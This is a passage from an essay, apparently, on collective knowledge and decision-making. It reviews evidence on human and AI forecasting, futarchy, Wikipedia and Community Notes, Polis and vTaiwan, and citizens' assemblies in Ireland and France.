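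They tried this on 4,974 questions with four older models that couldn't search the web. The best model's Brier score was 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came mostly from markets and crowds, yet adding the models improved those forecasts by 3.35 per cent. The models helped most on questions where few people had taken part. They also helped about twice as much if they hadn't seen the existing forecast first.

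Carro and colleagues cite other evidence for combining human and AI forecasts. In one study, models became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate when they saw the median human forecast, although averaging the human and model forecasts worked even better. In another, mixed crowds of two to 16 members beat all-human and all-AI crowds.

Most of this evidence comes from models that were clearly worse than good human forecasters, so it shows that weak AI can help strong crowds but leaves open whether people can still help the best AI. In other kinds of work, teams of people and AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone, although the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* describes a reanalysis that found this conclusion too pessimistic.

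### Voting on values and betting on policies

Hanson would give markets a much larger role. Under his system, *futarchy*, citizens would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and market prices would then determine the policies. For each proposal, traders would bet in one market on what welfare would be if the government adopted the proposal, and in another on what welfare would be if it didn't. The government would adopt the proposal if the price in the first market was higher. The exchange would refund all bets in the market whose condition wasn't met.

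The difficulty is that a price of this kind can be accurate and still give bad advice. Suppose the economy next year is equally likely to be strong or weak. A stimulus would add one percentage point to growth in either case, but the government is more likely to use it when the economy is weak:

| Economy | Growth without stimulus | Growth with stimulus | Chance of stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3% | 4% | 20% |
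| Weak | 0% | 1% | 80% |

If traders learn that the government has adopted the stimulus, they should conclude that the economy is probably weak. Expected growth is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 per cent. Without a stimulus, it is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 per cent. The prices therefore make the stimulus appear to reduce growth by 0.8 points, although it would add one point. The traders have made no mistake, because they are betting on what will happen alongside the policy rather than on what it will cause.

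Hanson replies that this happens only when those who decide know something the traders don't. If the government followed the prices, and insiders could trade until the moment of decision, traders would learn nothing new from the choice. He has also suggested deciding a small share of cases at random. In the example, deciding by coin toss would make the prices 2.5 and 1.5 per cent, which gives the right answer.

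His reply works in principle but would be hard to carry out. Officials would have to put everything they knew into the market, including secrets. Some decisions would have to be made at random, which few voters would accept for a choice about war. And if only a few decisions were random, traders would have little reason to study cases where their bets would probably be refunded.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI may be able to avoid the problem. A forecaster could estimate growth with and without the stimulus, first in a strong economy and then in a weak one. Ten such yes-or-no factors would make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for AI. Nobody has shown that this works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now testing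 AI on a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results.

Futarchy has had a few real users, mostly in cryptocurrency. Since late 2023, an organisation called MetaDAO has decided on proposals by comparing two prices for its token, one if the proposal passes and one if it fails, instead of counting token-holders' votes. This shows that such a system can keep running, but not that its decisions are good, because nobody sees what the rejected option would have done.

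In 2025 Optimism, another cryptocurrency project, ran a more informative trial in which a market and a committee each picked projects to receive grants. The market's picks attracted more deposits overall than the committee's, largely because of one project. But the traders used play money, and they greatly overestimated how much the projects would grow. A market can rank options well even when its estimates of their benefits are far off, which matters to anyone deciding whether to fund any of them.

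### Do institutions act on good forecasts?

Prediction markets have a poor record of adoption, even where they have forecast well. American intelligence agencies ran a classified internal market from 2010, and a 2018 study found its forecasts more accurate than those in the agencies' written analysis, but the market closed in 2020. A study of internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company found that their forecasts had up to a quarter less squared error than those of the companies' own experts. Still, few firms have made such markets a normal part of management.

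Some of this may be self-protection, since a public probability makes it easy to see later that a manager's promise was never realistic. De Neufville's more sympathetic explanation is that a single probability doesn't show a decision-maker why something is likely or what would change it, and asking human forecasters about every alternative is slow and expensive. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI can answer a minister's follow-up questions the same afternoon, so it may increase the use of forecasts more than another gain in accuracy would.

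Forecasters have also been weakest on AI progress, which matters a great deal to this debate. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. A government relying on these forecasts to time a halt would have been unprepared.

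### What people might still add

Good Judgment gives one example of people forecasting better than the market and an AI system. It describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates, in which the AI matched the market only because it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast at one point fell below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast of such a likely outcome is hardly evidence of better forecasting.

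In a proper test, researchers would lock in the best AI forecasts before the systems could see any human forecast or market price. People would answer the same questions without AI. Researchers would then use older questions to choose how much weight to give the human forecasts, and new questions to check whether the combined forecasts beat AI alone. Market prices couldn't serve as the human forecasts, since AI systems can trade too.

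If combining people's forecasts with an AI's reliably lowered the Brier score, the people's forecasts would contain information that the AI's lacked, even if they were less accurate on their own. Testing this would require many questions. For example, if the AI scored 0.1 and adding the people's forecasts lowered that by 3 per cent on average, and the improvement had a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions, researchers would need about 2,200 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

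Tests comparing human crowds with AI should include questions whose evidence isn't online, such as whether a factory will deliver on time or a village clinic will keep its only nurse. People on the spot have the best chance of improving on the AI's forecasts for these questions. If they added nothing even here, it would be hard to justify paying human crowds for accuracy. If they did add something, the next step would be to give the AI the factory's internal records and see how much of their advantage remained.

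## Wikipedia, Community Notes and other shared stores of knowledge

People can check a forecast once its date arrives, but they have no similar way to settle whether a photograph is genuine or how many people died in a famine. Somebody has to decide what to tell the public while people still disagree. Wikipedia and X's Community Notes leave that decision mostly to volunteers. AI companies trained their models on Wikipedia and similar sites, and now compete with those sites for readers.

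### How Wikipedia settles an argument

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and changes appear immediately. Three content rules require editors to support disputed claims with reliable published sources, leave out their own research, and give each view space in proportion to its support in good sources. Editors therefore summarize reliable sources instead of working out the truth for themselves, and many of their fiercest arguments are about which sources are reliable. In 2017, for example, editors of the English edition decided to stop citing the *Daily Mail* in most cases.

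Suppose someone adds a claim that a vaccine causes infertility and cites a blog:

1. Software may undo the edit within seconds if it looks like vandalism. Otherwise an editor who watches the page can undo it, which Wikipedians call *reverting*.
2. The first person should then argue the case on the article's *talk page* instead of putting the claim back. Anyone who reverts a page more than three times in 24 hours risks a block.
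3. If the two can't agree, they can ask other editors to comment. Someone who took no part then decides which side had the better arguments under the rules, which may not be the side with more supporters.
4. If the fight continues, an *administrator* can lock the page or block the people involved. The English edition has roughly 800 administrators, all of them volunteers whom other editors chose.

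Any reader can take part in most of these steps, but few do. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues examined nearly 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026). The share of active editors who took part in policy discussions fell from a peak of about 7 per cent to 0.8 per cent by June 2025. The busiest 1 per cent of editors also do a growing share of the work on articles and talk pages.

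A small group can take over a Wikipedia edition that has few other editors to resist it. For about a decade, a handful of administrators slanted Croatian Wikipedia towards far-right accounts of history and blocked people who objected. Volunteers from other editions banned the most powerful of them in 2020.

Reeves and colleagues report that the number of people editing English Wikipedia articles each month has fallen by 69 per cent from its early peak, and the number of edits by 55 per cent. Wikipedia's own count of people who make at least five edits a month fell less, from about 51,000 in 2007 to about 40,000 in the early 2020s. Most of the decline happened long before ChatGPT was released.

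### Accuracy and bias

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy dates back to 2005, when the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of articles on the same scientific subject, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, they found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. Britannica disputed many of these judgements. The test also covered only science, where editors have good sources and fewer political quarrels.

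Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu looked for political bias in 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles about American politics. They counted phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's, such as the Republicans' "death tax" for the tax on inheritances. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards Democratic phrasing than Britannica's, but the gap was smaller for articles with more revisions. Counting phrases measures slant, but it can't show which wording is more accurate.

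In 2019 a team that included James Evans, a co-author of *How AI Fails Us*, reported that Wikipedia articles whose editors came from both political sides tended to be of higher quality than articles whose editors mostly agreed. The study was observational, so the pattern may arise because important subjects attract both more varied editors and more work. Still, like Greenstein and Zhu's result, the finding suggests that an article improves when enough people with different views pay attention to it.

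Articles that few people read don't get this protection. One contributor to Chinese Wikipedia wrote more than 200 articles of invented medieval Russian history over about ten years before a novelist noticed in 2022.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

If volunteers chose notes by simple majority, the larger political camp would win every dispute. X instead favours notes that usual opponents both find helpful, a method called *bridging-based ranking*. (Polis, a tool for large online discussions, uses a related idea.) Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method under the programme's original name. It counts "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

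baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without any data on who is on the left or the right. "Viewpoint" is whatever best explains who tends to agree with whom. A penalty discourages large values, and it is five times heavier on the helpfulness and leniency terms than on the viewpoints, so the program explains as much as it can by viewpoint before it attributes ratings to a note's general helpfulness. In the 2022 version, X published a note if its helpfulness term reached 0.40.

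Suppose 80 raters belong to a left-wing camp with viewpoint −1 and 20 belong to a right-wing camp with viewpoint +1. The baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and we ignore the penalty.

| | Left approves | Right approves | Everyone | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 77% | −0.45 | 0.20 | Hidden |
| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | Published |
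| Note C | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% | −0.275 | 0.375 | Hidden |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.95 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.05 for the right, which matches the votes. In this example, the helpfulness term is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the baseline, so the 80 left-wing raters together have the same weight as the 20 right-wing ones. A majority vote would have ranked Note A above Note B.

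Note C shows a drawback of this method. It has the most support overall and may be a true correction that many right-wing raters don't want to hear, but it stays hidden. A note repeating a false belief that both camps share would pass easily. Agreement between opponents is therefore evidence that a note is true, but doesn't guarantee it. The published notes do seem accurate where somebody has checked. Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97 per cent of the Covid vaccine notes they examined to be entirely accurate.

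X's way of screening its raters may weaken the method. Since September 2022, volunteers have earned the right to write notes by giving ratings that match a note's eventual result. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters in the smaller camp then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and that controversial subjects attracted relatively fewer notes. They suspect that raters began to vote for the result they expected. But Elon Musk bought the company weeks after the change, and the programme was growing quickly, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the cause. The researchers did find that existing raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits their explanation.

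### Good corrections that arrive late

Wojcik and colleagues report that when Twitter showed notes to a random subset of users, those who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the post. While that experiment measured individual decisions, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect on a post's whole spread in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*. They followed 40,074 posts from 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note, and matched each post whose note was published with a blend of posts without a published note that had been spreading in the same way.

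Reposts fell by 45.7 per cent after a note appeared, but by only 11.4 per cent over the post's whole life, or 254 of the 2,230 reposts the average post would have had without a note. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the sharing had already happened when the note arrived. In July 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (Campbell, 2026) reported a plan to message users about posts that later receive a note. The messages might correct what people believe, but they can't undo the sharing.

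Most misleading posts never receive a published note. In the study by Slaughter and colleagues, only 16.9 per cent of posts did, even though volunteers had written a note for every one.

### Bots write and people rate

X opened note-writing to AI in September 2025. Over the next seven months, AI accounts wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. X published 18.0 per cent of the AI-written notes, compared with 8.9 per cent of those written by people. The median time for ratings to determine whether a note would be published was roughly six hours for both groups.

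By June 2026, a single AI writer was proposing 41 per cent of all notes and had written 52 per cent of those that X published, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by the Community Notes staff who built the writer. Renée DiResta, a researcher who built a rival bot to check claims about the midterm elections, objects that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system (DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). People still do all the rating, and X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can look for bias. But X now drafts many of the notes that volunteers rate, and its writer learns from past ratings to write notes that raters will like, whether or not the notes are correct.

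Published notes rose by 86 per cent, so AI did much more than replace human writers, though it may have replaced some of them. For every 100 notes published before AI arrived, 186 were published later. If X's AI writer still produced 52 per cent of those, everyone else produced about 89, and human writers had at least a tenth fewer notes published than before. However, the 86 and 52 per cent figures come from different months, and nobody has shown whether the bots discouraged human writers or whether those writers were leaving X anyway.

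Community Notes is now short of people willing to rate notes. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will publish it, and 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied a newer scheme, in which AI drafts a note and volunteers suggest changes, in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The suggestions made notes more helpful, but X published the resulting notes less often than those written by people or AI alone, and a lack of raters was a major reason. Forethought's plan to extend notes to the whole web would leave even fewer raters for each note.

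### Is AI taking Wikipedia's readers?

In October 2025 Marshall Miller, product director at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. The Foundation found the decline after improving its detection of bots posing as people. Miller blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often with text based on Wikipedia, and younger people's preference for social video. He warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

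Visits can fall over time for many reasons, so *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses a difference in when countries got Google's AI Overviews. Google began putting these short AI-written answers above its ordinary results in the United States in May 2024, but didn't show them by default in Germany or France at any point that year. The paper compares monthly visits from search engines before and after May 2024 for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German.

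Visits to the English articles fell by 15.7 per cent, and visits to the German ones by 10.8 per cent. AI Overviews therefore appear to have reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5.5 per cent (1 − 0.843/0.892). A comparison with French gives 4.8 per cent. Together these estimates imply a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

Roughly two-thirds of the English decline therefore had some other cause, such as quieter summer months or chatbots, which Germans were also using. But only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger than 5 per cent. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

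Losing readers matters most if it also drives away editors. The best evidence that it could comes from the Chinese government's block of Chinese Wikipedia on the mainland in October 2005. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that contributors outside the mainland, who could still edit freely, wrote about 43 per cent less after the block. But the block removed most of the audience and many fellow editors overnight, a more drastic change than AI Overviews caused.

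So far there is little sign of a similar collapse. Reeves and colleagues found that ChatGPT's release had no lasting effect on editors' discussion and policy work relative to their work on articles, but this comparison would miss a fall that affected both equally.

### Stack Overflow

The evidence of harm is much stronger for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Users asked roughly 100,000 questions a month when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 25,000 by the end of 2024, and a few thousand by the end of 2025. The number had been falling slowly since about 2014, and many users found the moderators unfriendly, so the site might have shrunk anyway.

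Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where its early version was of little use. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. This is good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the early decline. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found no such fall in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people also go there for company.

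Stack Overflow was more vulnerable to chatbots than Wikipedia because its readers supplied half of its content, the questions. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead posts no public question for anyone to answer. Wikipedia's editors who care about the French Revolution can go on improving its article even if readers ask a chatbot about the subject. Halting the development of more advanced AI probably wouldn't bring Stack Overflow's users back, since the chatbots they left for already exist.

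### Machine-written articles and AI as a helper

AI also adds to editors' work. Creston Brooks and colleagues ran detection software on new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 and flagged about 5 per cent as AI-written. They had set the software to flag only 1 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT. Many of the flagged articles were poorly sourced or promoted a business or a cause. AI can produce a fluent article with invented references in seconds, but editors need much longer to check it. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers for this reason within days of ChatGPT's release, and English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block AI-written text.

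According to one of its editors, Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only a fortieth as many active contributors, and it relies heavily on translation. In 2025 a volunteer used money from the local Wikimedia association to build WikiVault, an AI tool that translates articles and drafts new ones. Users have to switch it on themselves and take responsibility for the result, and every edit made with it is tagged.

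Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, found that only 55 people used WikiVault in its first ten months, but they produced 11.1 per cent of new articles and 27 per cent of all added text. Their articles were longer than comparable ones and drew a fair number of readers. The community soon couldn't review articles as fast as these editors could make them, so it organised extra reviewing and eventually limited use of the tool. Yoo belongs to the association that funded WikiVault, but the paper describes these problems openly.

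This is the best evidence for the reply that AI helps editors, though it applies mainly to experienced ones. But the translations also carried over English editors' choices about what to include and how to describe it, so a mistake or slant in one edition can spread to another. Readers who check a claim in two languages may mistake a translation for a second source.

The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI to take over routine work while people continue to make the judgements. It is also charging companies that take its articles in bulk, such as Google and Meta, and slowing down some of the programs that copy the articles, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). The payments may replace lost donations but won't bring in new editors.

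Musk's company xAI has tried to build an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, with AI instead of volunteers writing the articles, though many of them began as Wikipedia pages. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) reports that the AI was most likely to rewrite pages with many references, where human editors had already done most of the research. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that Grokipedia later stopped updating its entries. This shows that somebody has to keep paying for the upkeep, though one neglected project doesn't prove that AI can't maintain an encyclopedia.

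### A trend that would settle it

To judge whether shared stores of human knowledge will survive alongside advanced AI, it would be more useful to know how many experienced editors stay and how long mistakes last than to count page views. Page views can't show whether they will survive, because Wikipedia could lose half its readers to chatbots that quote it and still be as accurate as ever.

Researchers could pick articles at random every year, ask experts to check them, and use the edit history to see how long each error had gone uncorrected. They would need to compare subjects and languages where people often get answers from AI with those where they rarely do, because otherwise the decline that began in 2007 would look like an effect of AI. They should also count errors found by people separately from errors found by AI tools.

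If experienced editors left fastest where AI answers were most common, and errors there lasted longer each year for five years, that would be strong evidence that AI was destroying the shared resource it learned from. If errors were still corrected as quickly despite fewer editors, the Wikimedia Foundation's hope that AI can help would look justified. For Community Notes, the key measure is how many people still rate notes, since X can produce as many drafts as it wants.

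## Citizens' assemblies, online deliberation and mass voting

Wikipedia's editors can end many arguments by finding a better source, but a source can't settle whether abortion should be legal or who may drive a taxi. Some ways of making such decisions are still better than others.

Participants should know more about the subject at the end than they did at the start. A second group that hears the same evidence should reach much the same conclusion, because otherwise the result depends on who took part. Somebody with power has to act on the conclusion, and the resulting policy should do roughly what its supporters expected.

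Each of these tests can mislead. Participants can learn a lot from a one-sided briefing, two groups may agree because they share a prejudice, and governments often adopt recommendations they already favored. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on how opinions change and whether governments adopt recommendations, but very little on whether the resulting policies worked.

### How Polis finds common ground

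Polis is open-source software for consulting hundreds or thousands of people at once. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains how it works and analyses 119 conversations that organisers ran on it. The organiser writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add short statements of their own, but they can't reply to anyone else's. The software then:

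1. makes a table of votes, with a row for each person and a column for each statement;
2. finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and uses them to place everyone on a flat map, with people who voted alike close together;
3. divides the map into between two and five groups;
4. looks for statements that every group supports.

Engineers call the result of the last step *group informed consensus*, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines as opinions that people both inside and outside any given group would probably approve. Polis finds these opinions by multiplying the groups' estimated approval rates. Suppose 95 per cent of a group of 1,000 and 25 per cent of a group of 500 approve of a ban on Uber, while 70 and 68 per cent approve of compulsory insurance. The ban has more support overall (72 per cent against 69), but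 insurance scores 0.48 and the ban 0.24. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a simpler rule that ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least, which would also put insurance first.

The number of groups is one of Polis's least reliable results, though press reports usually lead with it. The software always produces at least two groups, even if everybody broadly agrees. It also starts each calculation from the previous one, so the result can depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards.

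The software also affects which statements people see. Other things being equal, a statement that ten people have all supported gets 121 times the priority of one that ten people have all rejected, so an unpopular idea may soon stop appearing. A bug switched this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026. The weighting may partly explain why more people agreed than disagreed with 82 per cent of statements.

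The typical first visit lasted four minutes and produced 28 votes, and only about 8.5 per cent of participants are known to have returned. When organisers accepted many new statements, the typical participant voted on 15 per cent of those available. Votes from such short visits give organisers useful information, but the participants haven't deliberated much.

### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is in vTaiwan, a public consultation process that grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied government buildings over a trade deal with China. According to Participedia, a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to a meeting of civic-minded programmers that December and asked for volunteers to build a place where the whole country could discuss policy. An early case, on rules for closely held companies, led to a new law in 2015, and the next big subject was Uber.

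Uber had entered Taiwan in 2013 as a technology company, but the government said it was running an unlicensed transport business. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants, who cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, or about 27 each. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that within days the software showed two groups, with about twice as many opponents of Uber as supporters, and that participants then began to write statements that might appeal to both sides, on matters such as passenger safety and insurance.

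Almost all participants agreed with seven statements, including that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, that private passenger vehicles should be registered, and that a driver should be free to join several fleets. Audrey Tang, a programmer from the Sunflower Movement who later became digital minister, brought the statements to talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. The government then adopted similar rules.

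The dispute went on for another three years, which popular accounts tend to leave out. FPRI's *Uber’s Taiwan Trauma* (2017) reports that in February 2016 a higher court reversed a ruling that had prevented the transport ministry from banning Uber. That December parliament raised the maximum fine for unlicensed ride services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million (about $780,000), the highest in the world according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). In 2017 Uber and the government agreed that Uber could work through car-rental companies.

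The government ended that arrangement in 2019. A new "Uber clause" required rental cars to charge by the hour or day and return to the garage after every trip, which Uber said would make its fares four times as high. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019) blames pressure from taxi drivers, an important voting bloc, before a presidential election. AmCham represents foreign businesses, but a former transport minister had also said that politicians courted taxi drivers. In October, Uber gave in and agreed to work with the taxi industry, according to Taiwan News.

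Nearly all of these outcomes fit the seven statements. People who want a "fair regulatory regime" can still disagree about whether an Uber driver needs a taxi licence. On that question, the courts, the fines and the taxi lobby seem to have mattered more than vTaiwan. The consultation probably showed officials that many people would accept a legal Uber under certain conditions. Moats and Tseng think it could have shown more, because the comments contained subtler positions than the division into two camps suggests.

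### Twenty-six cases, or twenty-six laws?

MIT Technology Review reported that in August 2018 vTaiwan's own website listed 26 cases and said that 80 per cent had resulted in "decisive government action". *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology* quotes a passage that puts the number at 20 out of just over 26, or about 77 per cent. Admirers of vTaiwan often make the stronger claim that 80 per cent of its cases led to action, or that it produced 26 laws.

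Later writers counted the cases as legislation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) says vTaiwan contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Tang helped to write, reports 28 issues, 80 per cent of which led to "legislative action".

A vTaiwan discussion can lead to government action without changing the law. In 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to break a long deadlock over online alcohol sales, and within weeks the government had put their suggestions into a bill. A new government then withdrew all pending bills, and this one never passed. *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that vTaiwan's organisers told People Powered they have no firm figures on how many policies their work directly shaped. The safest claim is that, by their own count, about 20 discussions had contributed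 to some kind of government action by 2018.

Sources also disagree about what the usual figure of 200,000 participants measures. MIT Technology Review describes it as the number of people who had taken part, Plurality as the number of users at the peak, and People Powered as the number of names on a mailing list.

Even on the generous count, vTaiwan handled fewer than 30 issues, most of them about digital technology, and no government had to follow its conclusions. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create it, called it "a tiger without teeth". Hsu says in Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that nobody has used it for a major decision since 2018. By 2025 it had five to seven active volunteers, about 50 people at each event and no direct government support. Some of its feedback on AI did reach Taiwan's human rights commission, and the volunteers say the commission reflected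 it in recommendations on a draft law.

Join, the government's own platform, has lasted better. Officials who agree to take part must answer point by point if a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures. When people petitioned for caning as a punishment for drunk driving and other crimes, the discussion shifted to prevention, including alcohol locks on cars. But officials don't have to act on a petition. Noveck also reports that Madrid's platform, Decide Madrid, collected 28,000 proposals from residents, one of which became policy.

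### Choosing people by lot

Participants in online consultations choose themselves, and at vTaiwan they are mostly educated people aged 20 to 40. A citizens' assembly tries to avoid this bias by choosing its members at random, much as a court chooses a jury, then paying or helping them to attend for several weekends.

Few people accept such an invitation, so organisers usually draw lots twice. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, they wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households and got roughly 1,700 volunteers. They then drew 110 of the volunteers at random, using quotas to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex, education, region and concern about climate change.

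The last quota matters because volunteers may not share the public's views. If 30 per cent of the public are very worried about the climate and are twice as likely as others to volunteer, they will make up about 46 per cent of the volunteers (0.6 out of 1.3). Quotas for age and sex may do little to correct this. Even with a perfect lottery, the number of very worried people in an assembly of 100 would vary by chance, usually between 21 and 39.

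In 2018 Irish organisers found that a recruiter had signed up seven replacement members through acquaintances instead of following the proper procedure.

Assemblies can make binding decisions if the stakes are small enough. Yang and Bachmann describe a committee of 37 residents in the Swiss city of Winterthur, formed through 300 random invitations, that gave CHF 381,500 to cultural projects in 2024. The committee divided half of the money by discussion and half by a formula. The formula gives each member an equal share of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares, so a minority can get something it wants.

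### Ireland's success and its failures

Ireland has used assemblies for much larger decisions. In 2016 it asked 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave a foetus a right to life equal to the mother's. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision whether to have an abortion. In April 2017, 64 per cent voted to allow abortion for any reason, a more liberal result than many politicians had expected.

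A parliamentary committee then endorsed repeal of the amendment, and the government published a draft law that would allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters approved the constitutional change, on a turnout of 64 per cent.

The assembly was a good guide to what voters would accept. It is less clear whether the assembly changed their minds, since polls already showed majority support for some reform. Its biggest effect may have been on politicians, who had avoided the subject for decades and could now see that ordinary people were willing to discuss it.

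A later assembly, on gender equality, was less successful. In 2021 it recommended that the constitution protect families not based on marriage, and that it replace a passage about women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to support care. In March 2024, 67.7 per cent of voters rejected the government's amendment on family and 73.9 per cent rejected the one on care, on a turnout of 44 per cent, although nearly all the main parties had supported both.

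The government had changed the assembly's proposals before the vote. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the care amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support it within families. Some disability campaigners opposed the amendment for that reason. Other voters didn't know what the family amendment meant by "durable relationships". Voters might also have rejected the assembly's own version, which wasn't on the ballot.

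Irish voters had rejected a deliberative body's proposal before. In 2015, 73 per cent of them voted against lowering the minimum age for presidents, on the same day that they approved same-sex marriage. Both proposals had come from the same convention of citizens and politicians.

### France's 149 proposals

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron gave 150 French people, also chosen by lot, the far broader task of finding fair ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly through regulations. After nine months they gave him 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three.

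Estimates differ on how many of the 149 proposals became law. The environmental news site Reporterre judged in 2021 that the government had taken up 10 per cent unchanged and 37 per cent in a modified or weaker form, and had dropped the other 53 per cent. A later study from the London School of Economics gave higher figures, with about a fifth carried out in full and about half in part. By these estimates, roughly 15 to 30 proposals went through as the citizens intended.

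The citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. The citizens met again in early 2021 to grade the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

Ireland's parliament received a proposal it could put to voters as one question, while the French government received a long list of proposals, many of which an industry or a ministry was ready to resist. That probably explains much of the difference in outcomes, though two countries are too few to be sure.

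### A deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the *deliberative poll* to find out what the public would think if it had time to study an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small moderated groups and question experts, then survey them again. Unlike members of most assemblies, participants don't have to agree on recommendations.

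In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend event called America in One Room. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same surveys without attending.

Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Each party became less supportive of one of its own policies, so the weekend didn't simply shift everyone left or right. A year later, participants were still more politically engaged than the comparison group.

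People whose views converge do not necessarily become more accurate, and most discussions have no moderators or balanced briefings. Without them, discussion can push groups further apart. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an experiment in Colorado in which groups of liberals moved further left after talking among themselves, while groups of conservatives moved further right.

Texas is a rare case where deliberation was followed by a policy whose results people could see. Between 1996 and 1998 its electricity companies ran eight deliberative polls, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from an average of 52 per cent to 84. In 1999 the state passed a law requiring more renewable energy, and Texas went on to lead the country in wind power. The polls seem to have helped the law pass, but federal subsidies, falling costs and abundant wind also helped wind power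 grow.

### Broad listening and other recent trials

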